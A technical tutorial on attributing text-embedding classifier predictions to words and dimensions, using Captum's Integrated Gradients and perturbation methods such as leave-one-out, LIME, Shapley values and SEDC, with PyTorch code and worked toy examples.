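Everything from the token ids to the prediction has to be in one PyTorch calculation. A token id is the token's row number in the encoder's table. *Bert classifier and integrated gradient using Captum*, a post on the PyTorch forum, has a typical layout, with BERT, its pooled vector and a linear layer from 768 numbers to five classes all in one module. For an encoder with averaging and scaling to length one, the module and the call to Captum could look like this:

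```python
class Classifier(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, encoder, head):
        super().__init__()
        self.encoder, self.head = encoder, head

    def forward(self, ids, mask):
        h = self.encoder(input_ids=ids,
                         attention_mask=mask).last_hidden_state
        m = mask.unsqueeze(-1)
        e = (h * m).sum(1) / m.sum(1)      # pooling
        e = F.normalize(e, dim=-1)         # length one
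        return self.head(e)

model = Classifier(encoder, head).eval()
lig = LayerIntegratedGradients(model, model.encoder.embeddings)
scores, delta = lig.attribute(
    ids, baselines=baseline_ids, target=0,
    additional_forward_args=(mask,),
    n_steps=50, return_convergence_delta=True)
token_scores = scores.sum(dim=-1)
```

The module has to repeat everything the production system does between the text and the prediction, including prefixes, pooling and scaling. It's worth checking that both give the same prediction before computing scores. A common mistake is to call the encoder through a convenience function that returns plain arrays. The numbers are right, but PyTorch can't trace them back to the words because it has no record of how the encoder produced them. Calling eval() turns off dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training and would make each pass slightly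 different.

The code uses LayerIntegratedGradients because Integrated Gradients needs points between the baseline and the document, and token ids have no useful points in between. If "late" is token 2,397 and padding is token 0, the halfway point is 1,198.5, which is not a token, and any whole number in between would just be an unrelated word. Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, explain that the table lookup is typically not differentiable either, so gradient methods start from the vectors it returns. LayerIntegratedGradients looks up the vectors for the baseline and the document, then follows a straight line between them. One can also compute the vectors outside the model and use the ordinary IntegratedGradients class with a wrapper described in Captum's *Utilities*, but this takes more setup.

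The baseline must have as many tokens as the document. Captum's *Interpreting BERT Models (Part 1)* replaces every ordinary token with padding and leaves the markers at the start and end in place. The markers are then the same in the baseline and the document, so their scores are zero. A fixed prefix such as E5's "query: " can also stay in the baseline if the person asking only cares about the document's own words.

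Leaving the baseline unspecified is risky because Captum then replaces every id with 0, including the ids of the markers. That id is padding in BERT's vocabulary, but Captum's *Utilities* describes 0 as a common id for the unknown-word token, and other vocabularies may use it for something else.

The target argument selects the output to explain. The film-review tutorial explains the raw score and uses the probability only for display, which is usually sensible because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1. The token scores then add up to a difference in raw scores, not to the 0.96 that the tutorial displays as the prediction for "It was a fantastic performance !".

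### From vector scores to word scores

Captum returns a score for every coordinate of every token vector. For a 200-token complaint with 768 coordinates per token, that is 153,600 scores. Adding up the scores for each token's coordinates gives 200 token scores and keeps the total unchanged.

Tokens are often pieces of words. BERT's tokenizer, for example, splits "empower" into "em" and "power". The natural score for the word is the sum of the two token scores, again because summing keeps the total unchanged. InseeFrLab's *Model Explainability*, the guide to a text-classification library with Captum built in, instead averages the scores over the letters of each word. If a tokenizer split "refund" into two equally long pieces with scores of 1/2 and 1/6, the sum would be 2/3 but the average only 1/3. Averages are fine for coloring text, but they make long and rare words look less important,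 and they don't add up to the model's output.

Captum's tutorials also change the scale, dividing the token scores by their Euclidean norm before displaying them. In the BERT tutorial, which explains how a question-answering model finds the start and end of its answer, the displayed totals of 1.43 and 2.00 are sums of these rescaled scores, so they don't measure how much the model's output changed. Comparing scores between documents requires the original values.

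BERT builds each starting vector from a word vector, a vector for the position and one for the segment of the text, and the BERT tutorial also uses Captum to score these three sources separately. For the prediction of where the answer ends, the word "kinds" gets 0.49 among the word vectors and 0.85 among the position vectors. The scores in each list are rescaled separately, so the higher position score does not mean that position matters more than the word.

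### Checking the sum

A computer can't evaluate the integral exactly, so it adds up gradients at a finite number of points. The convergence delta measures the error:

delta = (sum of all scores) − (f(v) − f(b))

Captum's *Integrated Gradients* uses 50 points by default. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 were usually enough to get within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. The film-review tutorial uses 500 and gets deltas between 0.00005 and 0.0007. Each point requires a forward and a backward pass through the encoder, so 500 points can be slow for a long document. Captum can process the points in smaller batches if memory runs out.

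If delta is too large, the first thing to try is more points, but this won't help if the attention mask differs between Captum's two calculations. Along the path, Captum runs the model on the document's ids and replaces only the chosen layer's output. For delta, it runs the whole model on the baseline ids. If a module builds its own mask by hiding padding tokens, every position stays visible along the path, but nearly everything is hidden in the baseline run because those ids are mostly padding. The two calculations then start from different outputs, and adding more points can't make them agree. Passing in the document's mask as an extra argument, as the code above does, avoids this.

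A small delta shows only that the arithmetic is accurate for the chosen baseline. Both columns in the table for document A have a delta of exactly zero, although their scores for "refund" differ.

### Vectors of length one

Scaling vectors to length one can make a baseline unusable. Suppose the toy encoder divides its average vector by that vector's length before passing it to the head. Document A's vector becomes (0.71, 0.71), and the output is about 2.12 instead of 3.

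With a zero baseline, the average at point α on the path is (α, α). Scaling turns this into (0.71, 0.71) for every α above zero, so the output is already 2.12 just after the start and never changes again. At exactly zero there is no direction to scale, and the output is undefined. The gradients don't vanish, though, because a very short vector changes direction easily. Multiplied by each token's vector, they are

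- the: −0.24 / α
- late: 0.47 / α
- refund: −0.24 / α

These add up to zero at every point (apart from rounding), but each grows without limit as α approaches zero, and the integral of 1/α from 0 to 1 is infinite. A computer still returns ordinary-looking numbers. If it adds up the gradients at 100 evenly spaced points ending at the document, "late" gets a score of 2.45. With 1,000 points the score is 3.53, and adding more points keeps raising it.

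PyTorch's scaling function avoids dividing by zero by replacing any length below a tiny constant, 10⁻¹² by default, with that constant. The baseline then has an output of 0, and an exact integral exists. But the whole rise from 0 to 2.12 happens in roughly the first trillionth of the path, where no practical calculation places a point, so delta stays at about −2.12. The exact score for "late" would be about 15, but a larger constant would lower it, so the score gives no useful information about the document.

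The padding vector (0, 1) avoids the division by zero and gives scores of about 0.003 for "the", 0.056 for "late" and 0.062 for "refund". These add up to only 0.12 because the padding text already has an output of 2. A baseline with an output closer to zero would be better. One could also explain the score before scaling, but that is not the output the classifier uses.

Most transformers shouldn't have this problem in its extreme form, because the position vectors, markers and constants inside the layers usually produce a nonzero final vector even when every word vector is zero. The path could still pass through a region where the final vector is very short. Scores that keep changing as the number of points increases are a warning sign of this.

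### Cut-off text and heads without gradients

The forum post's tokenizer cuts texts off at 512 tokens, as many do, and Captum returns no scores for the words after that. A display should mark those words as cut off rather than leave them uncolored, since a person would assume that an uncolored word was in the model's input and had little or no effect on the prediction.

The head can also be an obstacle, because many people train it in a separate library such as scikit-learn, which PyTorch can't differentiate. This is easy to fix for a logistic regression by copying its weights and constant into a PyTorch linear layer. If the original pipeline rescaled each coordinate before the regression, the PyTorch module must do the same.

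Integrated Gradients doesn't work when the head is a tree ensemble, such as a random forest or boosted trees. These models compare coordinates with thresholds, so their output stays constant until a coordinate crosses a threshold, and then it jumps. Suppose the toy head were a single rule that returns 3 if the second coordinate is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. On the path from the zero baseline to document A, the output jumps from 0 to 3 at the halfway point. The gradient is zero everywhere else, so Integrated Gradients gives all three words a score of 0. Completeness doesn't apply because the function isn't continuous, and delta has a magnitude of 3, the entire change in output. Copying the trees into PyTorch wouldn't change this. The alternative is to alter the text and observe the prediction, which Captum's perturbation classes can do for any head.

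### Scores at later layers

Captum can also compute scores for values inside the network. LayerIntegratedGradients accepts any layer, and Captum's *Layer Attribution* documents several related methods, including LayerConductance. LayerConductance moves the input along a straight line from the baseline to the document and records how much of the change in output passes through each value in the chosen layer. LayerIntegratedGradients instead follows a straight line between the layer's own values for the baseline and the document. Both can give complete scores, but they may divide the total change in output differently.

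These scores belong to positions, and after a few layers of attention a position no longer represents just its own word. Last-token pooling is the extreme case. At the final layer, the prediction depends only on the vector at the last position, so that position gets the entire score and every other position gets zero. The last position often holds an end marker, and a heat map of the final layer would then highlight only that marker, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model classified a complaint by its end marker.

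The BERT tutorial shows a milder version of this, computing conductance for all 12 layers of the question-answering model. For the start of the answer, the score at the question word "what" rises from layer one to layer nine and then declines over the last three. The word where the predicted answer starts, "to", has a relatively high score in the last two layers. Attention may have carried information from the question to that position by then. These layer scores are useful for studying where the model combines information, but the scores at the token embedding layer are better for finding which words mattered.

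### One coordinate at a time

Some encoders have no head, as when a company embeds its documents for a search system and wants to know what the vectors represent before anyone trains a classifier on them. Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari (2022), in *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations*, suggest treating each coordinate of the vector as a separate output. They worked with image models and mostly with simpler gradient methods, but the idea applies directly to document encoders. In Captum, the module returns the document vector and the target argument selects a coordinate.

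For document A, with the original unscaled toy encoder and a zero baseline, the scores are:

| Token | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| the | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| late | 0 | 4/3 |
| refund | 2/3 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 |

Each column adds up to one coordinate of (1, 1). Inspecting 768 such columns individually is impractical, so Bertolini and colleagues compare ways of combining them. A plain average can hide a word's influence because positive and negative scores cancel. Here, "the" changes both coordinates but averages to zero. Averaging the absolute values avoids this but tends to give almost every input some importance. They also propose using the variance across coordinates, which produces sparser maps.

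All of these summaries depend on the choice of coordinates, which is somewhat arbitrary because rotating every vector in a collection the same way leaves all the cosine similarities unchanged. The length of each row, however, doesn't depend on the rotation. For document A, the lengths are 0.47 for "the", 1.33 for "late" and 0.67 for "refund". They measure how far each word moves the vector, but not whether that movement matters for a particular task.

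A head supplies the weights for combining the coordinate scores. Bertolini and colleagues describe these scores as a basis for explaining any later task, with the weights coming from the task's own explanation. This is exact for a linear head, because the Integrated Gradients scores for a weighted sum of outputs are the weighted sum of the scores for each output. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (2022) explains this property for models that vote. The toy head's weights are 1 and 2, so "the" gets 1 × 1/3 + 2 × (−1/3) = −1/3, "late" gets 2 × 4/3 = 8/3 and "refund" gets 2/3, the same scores as before.

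With 768 coordinates and 50 points each, computing token scores separately for each coordinate takes 38,400 gradient calculations, instead of the 50 for a single prediction. This could still be worthwhile if a team trains many linear heads on the same encoder, because each document's table of scores can be reused for every head.

With a nonlinear head, the weights change along the path. Suppose the head multiplies the two coordinates. Its output for document A is 1 × 1 = 1, and its gradient at the document is (1, 1). Using that gradient as the weights gives 0 for "the", 4/3 for "late" and 2/3 for "refund", which add up to 2, twice the actual output. The average gradient along the path is (1/2, 1/2), which gives the correct scores, 0, 2/3 and 1/3. This averaging works because the toy encoder's output moves in a straight line from the baseline's vector to the document's. A transformer's output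 usually follows a curve, so the exact calculation has to combine the encoder's and head's gradients at every point of the path. Running Integrated Gradients on the encoder and head together does this automatically.

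## What can be explained from a stored vector alone

Integrated Gradients could score the words of document A because the encoder and the head formed one calculation. In many working systems, the calculation starts at the document vector instead. Captum can then explain how the head used the vector's coordinates, but it can't trace the prediction back to the words.

### How the encoder drops out

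A model most often has only stored vectors to work with because the embeddings were saved as a table. For example, one team embeds a million complaints and saves a file with one row per complaint and 768 columns. Another team trains a logistic regression on the file, treating the columns like a customer's age or the value of an order. If the encoder still exists, the second team can connect it to the regression and score words as usual. But the prediction code doesn't include the encoder, and the team may not know which one was used.

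Commercial services don't give customers the encoder. OpenAI's service returns the vector, the name of the model and the number of tokens, but no values for individual tokens. Customers can test altered texts only while the model is available, and companies withdraw old models. Cohere's *Retirement of Embed v2.0 and Aya Expanse / Vision 8B* (2026) lists three embedding models for which requests have failed since April 4, 2026. A head trained on their vectors still works for documents whose vectors are already stored, but nobody can get a vector for a new or altered text from Cohere's service.

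In 2026, OpenAI mistakenly announced by email that it would retire text-embedding-3-small. In the forum thread *Open Sourcing text-embedding-3-small after deprecation*, a developer complained that switching models would mean re-embedding an entire history. OpenAI corrected the announcement. Anyone who keeps a copy of an open encoder avoids the risk of losing access to it.

Gensim, a Python library that implements Doc2Vec, can save the whole model and later use it to infer a vector for a new document. A file with only the document vectors can't be used this way because it lacks the word vectors and prediction weights that inference needs. Even the whole model may not reproduce a stored vector, because inference is partly random. Andre (2018) ran inference twice on the same words and got vectors that differed in every coordinate (*gensim.models.doc2vec.Doc2Vec.infer_vector produces different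 vectors for the same input*). Before comparing a text's vector with and without some word, one should therefore check how much the vector varies between runs on the unchanged text.

### What a dimension score means

With only the stored vector and the head, the call to Captum is short:

```python
ig = IntegratedGradients(head)
scores = ig.attribute(e, baselines=b, target=0)
```

Here e is the stored vector and b is a baseline vector. Captum returns an array of the same size as its input, so a vector of 768 numbers gets 768 scores, one for each coordinate (also called a dimension). Coordinate 412 does not correspond to the 412th word of the document.

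For a linear head with weights w, the score of coordinate j is

sⱼ = wⱼ × (eⱼ − bⱼ)

Document A has the vector (1, 1), and the toy head has the weights (1, 2). With a baseline of (0, 0), the two coordinates get scores of 1 and 2, which add up to the output of 3. The second score means that changing the second coordinate from 0 to 1 adds 2 to the complaint score. This correctly describes the head, but it doesn't explain why the encoder gave the second coordinate a value of 1, which is what someone asking about words wants to know.

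Captum uses a baseline of zeros by default, but no document has that vector if the encoder scales its vectors to length one. The average vector of the collection is often a better baseline. Suppose that average is (1, 0), which the head scores as 1. Document A's dimension scores are then 0 and 2. The first is 0 because document A has the same value as the average in that dimension, so the second dimension accounts for the whole difference between document A's score of 3 and the baseline's score of 1.

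If the head is a tree ensemble, Captum's perturbation classes can replace one coordinate at a time with its baseline value and record the change in the prediction. This still tests coordinates rather than words. *What You Read Is What You Classify* (2026) notes that perturbing an embedding inside a text classifier likewise reveals more about its components than about the tokens behind it. Its method instead shrinks each token's entire vector, so that every change belongs to one token. This can't be done with a stored document vector, because pooling has already merged the token vectors.

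A stored vector can still help show whether the text mattered. Many models combine a document vector with other data, and Captum's *FAQ* shows how to pass in several arrays and get separate scores for each. Suppose the complaint model also adds 0.1 for every euro of the order's value. For document A and an order of 20 euros, the output is 5. The document vector's scores add up to 3, and the order's value gets 2. An auditor can report that the text contributed more than the order's value without knowing which words were responsible.

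### Why the vector and the head don't determine word scores

Documents A and B are enough to show this. "The late refund" and "a slow reply" share the vector (1, 1) and the output 3, but with a zero baseline their words have different scores:

| Document A | Score | Document B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | −1/3 | a | 0 |
| late | 8/3 | slow | 2 |
| refund | 2/3 | reply | 1 |

A method given only the vector and the head receives the same information for both documents. It would have to return the same three numbers for both, so it would be wrong about at least one.

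This argument needs two texts with the same vector, which real encoders rarely produce. So suppose instead that the text is known, because someone kept it or recovered it by embedding inversion. A different encoder could have these token vectors:

| Token | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 0) | 0 |
| late | (0, 3) | 2 |
| refund | (3, 0) | 1 |

The average is again (1, 1), and the head again returns 3. The text, the head and the averaging rule are also the same as before, but the word scores are 0, 2 and 1 instead of −1/3, 8/3 and 2/3. Someone who has the text and the stored vector can't tell which encoder produced the vector, so they can't tell which scores are right.

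If the baseline's output is known, the stored data fix the sum of the word scores, but they put no limit on how that sum is divided among the words. For example, any three numbers that add up to 3, such as −10, 6 and 7, can be the scores of three words. If each word's vector has its number in both coordinates, the vectors are (−10, −10), (6, 6) and (7, 7). These average to (1, 1), and each word's score equals its number.

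Attribution depends on how the encoder's output changes when its input changes, but a stored vector records the output for only one input. Similarly, knowing that a function equals 5 at x = 2 isn't enough to tell whether it is rising or falling there. Methods that delete words instead of computing gradients also need the encoder, to compute the vector of the shortened text.

The argument applies to one document at a time, but someone with a large archive of texts and their vectors can learn something about the lost encoder. In the toy case, if one knows that the encoder averages, each document gives an equation for the vectors of its words, and with enough different documents one can solve for the whole table. For a transformer, one could train a substitute encoder on the archive and use it to compute word scores. But two substitutes might reproduce the stored vectors about equally well and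 still respond differently when a word is missing. A substitute's scores would deserve more trust if it correctly predicted small differences between the stored vectors of nearly identical texts it had not seen in training.

### Rotating the axes

Dimension scores have a problem of their own, because they depend on the axes that the vectors happen to use. Rotate the toy model's plane by 45 degrees, moving both the document vector and the head's weights:

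- the vector (1, 1) becomes (0, √2)
- the weights (1, 2) become (−1/√2, 3/√2)

The output is 0 × (−1/√2) + √2 × 3/√2 = 3, as before, but the dimension scores have changed from 1 and 2 to 0 and 3. Depending on the angle of rotation, the first dimension's score can be anything from about −0.08 to 3.08, and the second's makes up the rest of the total. Rotating all documents the same way leaves every prediction, distance and cosine similarity unchanged, so the model's behaviour gives no reason to prefer one set of axes.

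*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes a method that inserts an extra layer to rotate a network's internal values and then rotate them back. This leaves the network's decisions unchanged but makes it possible to look for a rotation whose axes correspond to recognisable concepts. The original axes seldom do. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that words with positive sentiment may have similar vectors, but that a single coordinate is unlikely to represent positive sentiment.

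Rotations also happen in practice. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) tests ways of compressing text embeddings that include random rotations and PCA, a method that replaces the axes with the directions in which a collection varies most. Classification results stayed close to the original even under substantial compression, so a classifier's good accuracy doesn't show that the database still uses the encoder's own axes. Two teams could train logistic regressions on differently rotated copies of the same vectors, with the usual penalty on large weights and without rescaling the columns, and get the same predictions but different dimension scores. Doc2Vec can create a similar situation without compression, because repeated training on the same texts gives roughly equally useful vectors in different positions.

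Even with fixed axes, a high score for one coordinate doesn't show that it holds information that the others lack. Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, tested six encoders on 26 tasks and found that performance fell by less than 10% when they removed up to half of the coordinates at random. This suggests that much of the information is spread over many coordinates, so a head trained without the highest-scoring one might make almost the same predictions.

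Some explanations don't depend on the axes. The sum of the scores for the whole vector stays the same under rotation, as long as the baseline rotates too, so the comparison between the text and the order's value still holds. A list of the most similar documents in the archive also stays the same. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) discusses explanations of this general kind, which identify influential training examples instead of parts of the input. For document A, the most similar message in the archive would be "a slow reply", at a distance of zero. A clerk would learn what kind of message the classifier treats the same way, but should not conclude that the customer wrote about a reply.

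### When dimension scores are useful

Dimension scores can be good explanations if each dimension has a known meaning. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (2026) is part of a line of work that builds vectors from answers to questions about the text. Other methods make each coordinate the text's similarity to a fixed anchor text. Suppose the second coordinate of the toy vector recorded the answer to "Does the message mention a delay?" A score of 2 for this coordinate would be a reason that a customer could understand and dispute, though it wouldn't point to the word "late". Rotating the vectors would now destroy the coordinate's meaning by mixing this answer with the answers to other questions.

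One can also try to create meaningful axes after the vectors have been made. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) describes two methods for word vectors. Densifier looks for a rotation after which the first few coordinates correlate with chosen linguistic features. POLAR builds each axis from a pair of antonyms by subtracting one word's vector from the other's. Dufter and Schütze (2019), in *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings*, found a direct way to calculate rotations like Densifier's and used them to remove gender bias from word vectors. For stored document vectors, this kind of rotation needs labelled documents, which an archive may contain. POLAR would need vectors for the antonyms from the same encoder, so it's less useful once the encoder is gone. Another option is to rewrite the vector as a larger set of sparse features.

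A name for an axis needs checking, because people can find a theme in almost any list. For word vectors, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* describes an intrusion test. Annotators see the five words that rank highest on a dimension and one word that doesn't belong, and try to pick the intruder. If they can't, the dimension probably has no meaning that people recognise. One could run the same test with the messages that rank highest on a coordinate.

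Some encoders produce dimensions that have a structure but no names. Google trains its Gemini embedding models with Matryoshka Representation Learning, which makes the first part of each vector usable as a shorter embedding. According to Google's guide *Embeddings*, the first 768 coordinates of gemini-embedding-001 score 67.99 on a standard set of embedding tests, compared with 68.16 for the first 2,048 and 63.31 for the first 128. Adding up the dimension scores separately for the first 128 coordinates and for the rest would show how much a prediction relies on the coarse part of the vector, but not what either part is about.

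Training coordinates to be independent of each other doesn't guarantee that each one means something either. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested image networks trained this way and found that how well the coordinates were separated seemed unrelated to how interpretable their attribution maps were.

Dimension scores also help engineers find faults. If one coordinate accounts for most of the output for every document, someone may have forgotten to rescale a column or imported it incorrectly. An engineer can notice this pattern without knowing what the coordinate represents.

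### What to save when indexing documents

Most of these problems are cheap to prevent when a team first embeds its documents. Besides the vectors, it should save:

- the text exactly as the encoder received it, and the original document if cleaning changed it
- the exact version of the encoder and its tokenizer, with the weights if they are available
- the preprocessing and settings, including prefixes, the maximum length, pooling, the size of the output and any scaling
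- every later change to the vectors, such as a rotation matrix or the rounding that the database applied

Reproducing a stored vector requires knowing the encoder's settings and input format as well as its name, as Google's two text embedding models show. Gemini-embedding-001 takes the task as a separate setting, while gemini-embedding-2 takes it as part of the text, such as "task: classification". If a customer requests a vector with fewer dimensions, the newer model automatically scales it to length one and the older one doesn't. Given a list of texts, the older model returns a vector for each, but the newer one may combine them into a single vector. Google also warns that vectors from the two models are incompatible, so a team can't use the newer model to explain a prediction that a head made from the older model's vectors.

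Gemini-embedding-001 accepts up to 2,048 tokens, and gemini-embedding-2 accepts up to 8,192. Google says in its PDF instructions that the newer model silently cuts off longer inputs. That model also reads an image of each PDF page along with the text, so word scores could not account for everything in a PDF's vector.

Doc2Vec users should record in the stored file whether they scaled the vectors, since both versions are in use. Larchev (2016), in *doc2vec.infer_vector produces a non-normalized vector*, asked why Gensim doesn't scale them to length one. The answer was that this is intentional and that unscaled vectors sometimes work better in later models.

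### Saving a table of contributions

A team that expects to lose its encoder can compute word contributions in advance. Bertolini and colleagues suggest scoring each token on each dimension, which gives a table with a row per token and a column per dimension. For document A, the rows were (1/3, −1/3) for "the", (0, 4/3) for "late" and (2/3, 0) for "refund".

Each column adds up to the document's value minus the baseline's value for that dimension, so the team should save the baseline's vector too. Comparing the column sums with these differences is also an easy way to check that the table belongs to the stored vector.

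The table can be used to explain linear heads trained after it was made. Suppose someone later trains a head with the weights (2, −1) to recognise billing questions. Its output for document A is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1. Multiplying each row by the weights gives 1 for "the", −4/3 for "late" and 4/3 for "refund", which add up to 1. Integrated Gradients would give the same scores if the encoder were still available. If the database rotates its vectors, the team can keep the table usable by applying the same rotation to each row. This doesn't work for scaling to length one, so if the head receives scaled vectors, the team should compute the table for the scaled output.

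The table can also be used without a head. Crabbé and van der Schaar propose using the document's own vector as the weights, which gives each word a score for its contribution to the whole representation. For document A, the weights are (1, 1) and the scores are 0 for "the", 4/3 for "late" and 2/3 for "refund", which add up to 2, the squared length of the vector. Rotating the axes doesn't change these scores, so they avoid the main weakness of dimension scores.

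For a nonlinear head, the table gives only an approximation, with the head's average gradient between the baseline's vector and the stored vector as the weights. The word scores then add up to the correct total, but that total may be divided wrongly among the words, because a transformer's output usually doesn't move in a straight line between those two vectors. For a logistic regression, the table is exact for the raw score and approximate for the probability. A tree ensemble's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the method fails, but the table can still show which words raised a coordinate that the trees compare with a threshold.

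The table is also local in that it describes one text relative to one baseline. It doesn't contain the vector the encoder would produce without "late", because removing a word changes how the other words interact in a transformer.

The main drawback of the table is its size. A document of 500 tokens with 768 dimensions needs 384,000 numbers, or about 1.5 megabytes at 32 bits each. That is 500 times as much as the vector, and a million such documents would take about 1.5 terabytes. The text of the same document takes only a few kilobytes. With an open encoder, it usually makes more sense to save the text and one copy of the weights, and compute the scores on request. The table is worth storing mainly for documents whose predictions someone may have to justify after the encoder is gone. A team with a closed encoder can't compute the table, because doing so requires gradients.

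## Scoring words by deleting them and embedding the text again

Perturbation methods all change the text and measure how the prediction changes, so they work even with a closed encoder, where Integrated Gradients can't be used. For example, a user can delete "late" from a complaint, request a new vector, run the head on it and compare the two predictions.

### Deleting one word at a time

The simplest perturbation method, leave-one-out, deletes each word in turn. If x∖i is the text x without word i, the word's score is

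dᵢ = g(F(x)) − g(F(x∖i))

where F is the encoder and g the head, as before. Document A, "the late refund", has an output of 3, and the three deletions give:

| Deleted word | Remaining text | New vector | New output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | late refund | (1, 2) | 5 | −2 |
| late | the refund | (1.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| refund | the late | (0.5, 1.5) | 3.5 | −0.5 |

Deletion gives "refund" a negative score, whereas Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gave it 2/3. That comparison replaces "refund" with a zero vector, and the encoder still divides by three. Deletion leaves only two words, so each makes up half of the average instead of a third. As one-word messages, "the", "late" and "refund" would score −1, 8 and 2, and the document's output is their average, 3. "Refund" scores above zero but below 3, so deleting it raises the average.

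The same reasoning gives a general formula for average pooling with a linear head. If uᵢ is the output for word i alone and ū is the document's output, then

dᵢ = ū − (nū − uᵢ) / (n − 1) = (uᵢ − ū) / (n − 1)

These scores add up to zero, as differences from an average always do: −2 + 2.5 − 0.5 = 0. They compare each word with the rest of the document and don't divide the output of 3 among the words. In the message "late late late", every word would get a score of 0, although the output is 8. The formula isn't exact for a transformer, because deleting a word also changes the vectors of the words around it, but if the encoder averages those vectors, the remaining words still get more weight.

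Replacing the word with a filler instead of deleting it avoids the reweighting. If the filler has the vector (0, 1), like the padding token in the earlier example, the scores become −1, 2 and 0, the same as those from Integrated Gradients with a padding baseline. Deletion is better for finding out what the model would have predicted for a message without the word.

Leave-one-out also works with heads that have no useful gradient. One example is the rule that returns 3 if the second coordinate is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Only deleting "late" brings the second coordinate below 0.5, so "late" scores 3 and the other two words score 0.

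### Deleting several words at once

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, deletes random groups of words and fits a simple model to the results:

1. Choose at random which words to keep, and record the choice as a list z of ones and zeros.
2. Embed the shortened text and run the head.
3. Give the result more weight if the shortened text is similar to the original.
4. After many repetitions, fit a linear model that predicts the output from z.

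The scores are the coefficients φᵢ that minimise

Σ π(z) × (g(F(x_z)) − φ₀ − Σ φᵢzᵢ)²

where x_z is the shortened text and π(z) its weight. Many versions add a penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero. Document A has only seven nonempty subsets of words, so no sampling is necessary. With equal weights and no penalty, the coefficients are −3 for "the", 3.75 for "late" and −0.75 for "refund".

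Shapley values also use many subsets. They average the change in output from adding a word over every order of adding the words:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S))

Here S runs over all sets of the other words, and f(S) is the prediction for a text with only the words in S. The Shapley values add up to the output for the full text minus the output for the empty text. SHAP, a widely used family of methods, estimates them. One of these methods, KernelSHAP, uses the same kind of regression as LIME, with weights chosen so that the coefficients equal the Shapley values if the regression includes every subset.

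If the empty text has an output of 0, the scores for document A are:

| Method | the | late | refund | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | −1/3 | 8/3 | 2/3 | 3 |
| Leave-one-out | −2 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| LIME, all subsets, equal weights | −3 | 3.75 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Shapley values | −2 | 4.75 | 0.25 | 3 |

All four rank "late" first, but they differ on whether "refund" raises the score. The Shapley values also depend on the output for the empty text. If that output were 3 instead of 0, every Shapley value would fall by 1 and the value for "refund" would become negative. A transformer usually has some output for an empty text because the start and end markers remain. If a service rejects an empty request, one has to use a neutral text instead.

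### The smallest deletion that changes the class

A person who receives a decision may care less about scores than about which words it depended on. Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, define an explanation as a set of words E in the document such that

- removing every word in E changes the predicted class, and
- removing only some of the words in E does not.

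Suppose the toy classifier calls a message a complaint if its output is above 1. For document A, the explanation is {late}, because removing "late" lowers the output to 0.5. Document B, "a slow reply", also has an output of 3, but no single deletion changes its class. Removing "slow" lowers the output to 1.5, and removing "reply" leaves it at 3. Removing both leaves only "a", which has an output of 0, so the explanation is {slow, reply}. Leave-one-out would give "reply" a score of 0, even though removing "slow" changes the class only if "reply" is removed too.

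Trying every combination takes far too long for most documents, so Martens and Provost search greedily. Their algorithm, SEDC, first deletes each word separately. It then takes the deletion that moved the score furthest towards the other class, tries deleting each remaining word as well, and continues in this way until the class changes. It skips any combination that contains an explanation it has already found. They prove that the first explanation SEDC finds is as small as possible for linear models on word counts. This also holds for an averaging encoder with a linear head if no word occurs twice, since the greedy search then removes words in order of their individual outputs uᵢ. For other models a smaller set may exist, but Martens and Provost searched for one for up to two hours per explanation and shortened fewer than 1% of the explanations, each by one word.

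SEDC was tested on 25,706 web pages from a firm that keeps advertisements away from adult content. With a limit of 30 words, it explained 84% of the test pages for a linear classifier, and the smallest explanations averaged 15.1 words. Some words that looked odd, such as "welcome" and "enter", came from the entrance pages of adult sites, where visitors confirm their age. Pages that the model had apparently flagged by mistake had shorter explanations than correctly flagged ones (9.2 words compared with 15.3). Some of the explanations for these apparent mistakes showed that the human label was wrong, not the model.

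These classifiers worked on word frequencies, but the search only needs a score for each shortened text, so it applies to embeddings too. It's less useful for explaining why a message was *not* classified as a complaint, because often the message contained nothing that the classifier associates with complaints, and deleting words can't change that.

### Setting it up in Captum

Captum has classes for most of these methods, including FeatureAblation (leave-one-out), Lime, KernelShap and ShapleyValueSampling. According to Captum's *Base Classes*, the function they explain can be a PyTorch model or any modification of its forward function, so it can call an embedding service. It must do so to score words, because a function that starts from a stored vector gives scores only for the vector's dimensions.

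By default these classes replace a feature with a baseline value instead of removing it. To delete words, one can give Captum a row of ones, one per word, and let the function build the text from it:

```python
words = text.split()

def score(keep):                    # one row per shortened text
    texts = [" ".join(w for w, k in zip(words, row) if k)
             for row in keep.tolist()]
    vectors = torch.tensor(embed(texts))   # the embedding call
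    return head(vectors)

keep_all = torch.ones(1, len(words))
scores = FeatureAblation(score).attribute(
    keep_all, baselines=0, target=0, perturbations_per_eval=50)
```

Captum changes a single 1 in the input to 0, and the function drops the corresponding word. The last argument lets Captum send up to 50 shortened texts in one request. KernelShap accepts the same function and input. The function should add any prefix the encoder needs. If the encoder cuts texts off at 512 tokens, one should shorten the document to that length before deleting anything. Otherwise, deleting an early sentence brings in words from beyond the limit, and the score reflects both changes.

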